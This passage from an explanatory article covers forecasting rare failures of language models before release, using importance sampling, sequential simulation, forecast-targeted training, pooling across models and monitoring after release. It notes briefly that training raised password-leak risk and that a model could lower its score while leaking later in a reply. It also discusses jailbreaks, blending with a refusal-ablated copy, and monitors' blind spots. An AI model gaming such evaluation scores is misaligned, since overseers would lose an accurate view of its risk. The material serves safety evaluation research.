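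The method starts with random versions of a problem, finds the ones the model gets wrong, and makes the values in those versions more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it samples from the learned distribution and reweights the results. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. Most reductions were far smaller, often between twofold and tenfold. The best case depended on taking a majority vote over 16 answers, which removes random slips and leaves the consistent errors. With a vote over four answers on the same template, the reduction almost disappeared.

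"Five nines" means one failure in 100,000, but the most precise estimates were for failure rates between about one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Where a model never failed, Kim and colleagues could only put an upper limit of about one in 200,000 on the rate. Their search also relies on failures found in earlier rounds, so it has nothing to build on if those rounds find none.

### Sequential simulation

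Sequential simulation reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. Let F₁, F₂, …, F_m be increasingly extreme events, each of which includes all the later ones. The probability of the last is

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1})

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ given that F₁ has happened. Three steps of one in ten and one of one in three make an event of about one in 3,000, and each step is common enough to measure.

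Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the most extreme responses, which set a threshold. They then made small random changes to those 100 to produce new prompts, rejecting any change whose response fell below the threshold. Once they had 1,000 prompts again, they repeated the selection at a higher threshold.

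The next table shows the chain for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort.

| Response length reached | Share of the previous group | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% | 0.01 |
| 8,118 tokens | 10% | 0.001 |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% | 0.000335 |

The whole chain took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of independent prompts would have produced about one response of that length. The method needs only the model's responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. In four cases where Eshra and colleagues could compare it with direct sampling, the average estimates agreed. The researchers do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

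Sequential simulation works only if near misses lead toward the failure. A prompt that fails because of one secret phrase may have no near misses, and the chain could move toward a milder problem instead. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this kind of difficulty. In their study, a related method that makes small changes to responses and scores them found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

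Other researchers have looked inside the model for better signals of near misses. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal representations to decide which partly written responses to continue, so they don't need an altered copy of the model. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) run the whole chain on activations instead of text. Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an activation method from Wu and Hilton could score better because it tended to overestimate. The best method therefore depends partly on which error the developer most wants to avoid.

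Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how common these behaviors are in deployment. No user wrote the prompts. A formula selects each prompt's 40 tokens from the vocabulary of another model, called the surrogate. A different surrogate produces different prompts and can give a very different result. For one Nvidia model, the probability of an extremely long response was 54.5% with one surrogate and 0.93% with another. Both figures are valid, but for different sets of prompts. Comparing models on the same set is still useful, but multiplying either figure by the number of deployment queries would be meaningless.

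### Training a model to have a forecastable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the straight-line forecast works better. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the usual line to the evaluation scores and adjust the model to reduce

L = Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

The sum covers the deployment scores that are rarer than anything in the evaluation set. The weights wⱼ make every tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. The loss penalizes overestimates as much as underestimates.

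A model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous, because raising the evaluation scores would correct a forecast that is too low. This seems to have happened when Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard in the password game, where users try to extract a secret word. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their safeguard uses a query's score to adjust the model only when the adjustment would lower that score. An adjustment for one query can still raise the score of another, so they also measured the risk separately.

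With the safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game, which would reduce the typical miss from a factor of 57 to less than 2. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterward, reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In the gridworld, where an agent must avoid traps, the new method reduced the error 14-fold, but training the agent to score more points did about as well, with a 15-fold reduction. The new method did better there only after a further correction to the forecasts, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold.

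Training might also lower the score without preventing the failures. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could score lower by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model given the same training and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training.

The evidence still comes from narrow tasks and small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The test sets contained the same kinds of attack as the training sets, so the results don't show that the method would make unanticipated kinds of failure forecastable. On real toxic prompts, early training runs ruined the models' replies. A gentler version of the training preserved them and reduced the error by a factor of 3.2, with improvements in 33 of 40 test sets.

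Training also requires scores at deployment scale, so a developer training for ten billion queries in the same way would have to score sets of that size, which defeats much of the purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful for making many forecasts from small sets.

### Borrowing data from similar rivers

Hydrologists pool records when a single river has too few floods. The index flood method assumes that every river in a group has the same flood curve apart from its size:

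Q_S(T) = C_S × Q_R(T)

Here Q_S(T) is the T-year flood at site S, Q_R(T) is the curve that the group shares, and C_S is a typical flood at the site. A short record can give a reasonable estimate of C_S, and records from the other rivers provide the estimate of the tail.

The danger is grouping rivers that aren't alike. *A Regional Bayesian POT Model for Flood Frequency Analysis* (Ribatet, Sauquet and colleagues, 2008) measured the effect of this at gauges in France. The researchers pretended that the Brévenne river had only five years of data and compared estimates of its 20-year flood with the estimate from all 37 years. They used four groups of rivers and a standard test of how much the rivers differ, which counts a result below 1 as acceptably similar.

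| Group of rivers | Difference statistic | Typical error, index flood | Typical error, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very mixed | 7.1 | 37% | 18% |
| Slightly mixed | 1.4 | 28% | 11% |
| Similar | 0.2 | 27% | 8% |
| Most similar | −0.6 | 26% | 25% |

Using only the Brévenne's own five years of data gave an error of 39%, so pooling with very different rivers barely helped. The Bayesian method uses data from the other rivers to form a starting estimate, which the river's own data can override. It did much better with most groups but worst with the most similar one. The rivers in that group were so alike that the method's estimates were too certain, even though its estimate of the Brévenne's typical flood was wrong. This didn't happen at the other two gauges studied. The 37-year estimate is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 69 to 201 cubic meters per second, so small differences between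 the methods mean little.

*Regional Pooling in Extreme Event Attribution Studies* (2023) describes the same tradeoff for extreme weather. Pooling data from a larger region reduces random error but may add bias, because places that don't belong together can pass the statistical test for pooling.

### What counts as a similar model?

Applied to two AI models, the index flood assumption would be that −log p on one model's tail is a constant multiple of −log p on the other's. Safety training would satisfy this if it squared every elicitation probability, which doubles every −log p, but not if it had no effect on the riskiest queries.

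Sharing a developer isn't enough to justify pooling data from different models. Eshra and colleagues gave three of Alibaba's Qwen models prompts from the same distribution and estimated how often each model's responses would reach 20,000 tokens. The estimates were 0.39% for Qwen3-14B, 7.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 38.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. Different rates don't rule out pooling, since the index flood method allows for rivers of different sizes, but the tails would need similar shapes.

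Similarity in the tail is hard to test with few scores. If a developer estimates the slope of each of two tails from ten scores on separate queries, a standard test at the 5% level detects a difference only when the estimates differ by a factor of about 2.5 or more. But a much smaller difference can matter. In the running example, if scores rose 1.5 times as fast beyond the one-in-100 level, the worst-query risk for 100,000 queries would be 0.11 instead of 0.017.

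Pooling ten scores from each of 20 models could reduce the standard error of a shared slope from about 32% to 7%. This assumes the scores are independent, but if every model answers the same queries, one unusually dangerous query can raise every model's scores. A more direct check of pooling is to leave out one model at a time, forecast its tail from the others, and compare the forecast with a large test of that model.

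The model most similar to the one being studied may be a modified version of it. Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B with a copy that no longer tended to refuse, and measured how often various blends complied with harmful requests. The log of the compliance rate was roughly linear in the original model's share of the blend, and they extended this trend to the original model.

This method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling to distinguish queries the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. However, ranking queries correctly is easier than estimating their exact probabilities. The straight line is also another empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

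Query populations that are similar enough for forecasting common misbehavior can also be too different for a tail forecast, which requires similar shares of the dangerous kinds of query. For example, old public conversations gave OpenAI rough forecasts of common misbehavior, but they could become a poor source even for chatbots once people find a new jailbreak.

### The query mix is still an input

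To forecast an overall failure rate, the developer still has to weight each query's elicitation probability by its share of deployment traffic. Importance sampling can estimate the probabilities, or the weighted total once the developer has chosen the shares, but not the shares themselves. Kim and colleagues weighted every version of a math problem equally. On the juggling problem, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate would rise by about 80% if real users asked about the fraction 2/7 twice as often as equal weighting assumes, and fall by about 80% if they never asked about it.

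The developer can at least reweight the same scored queries for several possible mixes to see how much the forecast depends on the mix. Replaying past conversations provides a realistic mix for ordinary use, but those conversations predate the release and contain too few of the rarest queries.

### What measurement after release adds

After release, the developer can sample the queries that real users send to the complete system, and this evidence can soon outweigh a forecast. Suppose the forecast is 1.3 failures per million replies, and the developer gives it the same weight as one failure observed in about 770,000 graded replies. If 10 million graded replies then contain 40 failures, the combined estimate is 3.8 per million, close to the observed rate of 4. The French gauges showed a similar pattern. On the Yzeron river, local data alone beat the index flood estimates from three of the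 four groups once the record was longer than 15 years.

Rarer failures need a more selective sample. Suppose a billion replies contain 200 failures, and an automated monitor flags a million replies that include 180 of them. Grading a random 100,000 of the flagged replies should find about 18 failures, which multiplied by ten gives an estimate of about 180. But a random 100,000 of the unflagged replies would almost certainly contain none, and at 95% confidence that result would still allow for up to 30,000 failures among all the unflagged replies. Targeted monitoring therefore gives a good estimate of the failures it is designed to catch, but the upper limit on total failures still depends on what it misses.

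A gradual release limits the harm while this evidence accumulates. If one in a million replies fails and full use is ten billion replies a day, releasing the model to 1% of traffic would produce about 100 failures on the first day instead of 10,000. OpenAI's limited internal release of a model for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure. But early users may differ from later ones, and people who want to misuse the model may need time to find its weaknesses.

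Measurement after release can't replace a forecast when even one failure would be unacceptable. It is also less useful for harms that take months to appear or that nobody reports. When a major update changes how the system fails, the old version's record is only evidence about a similar model, and the developer has to recheck how similar the two versions are.
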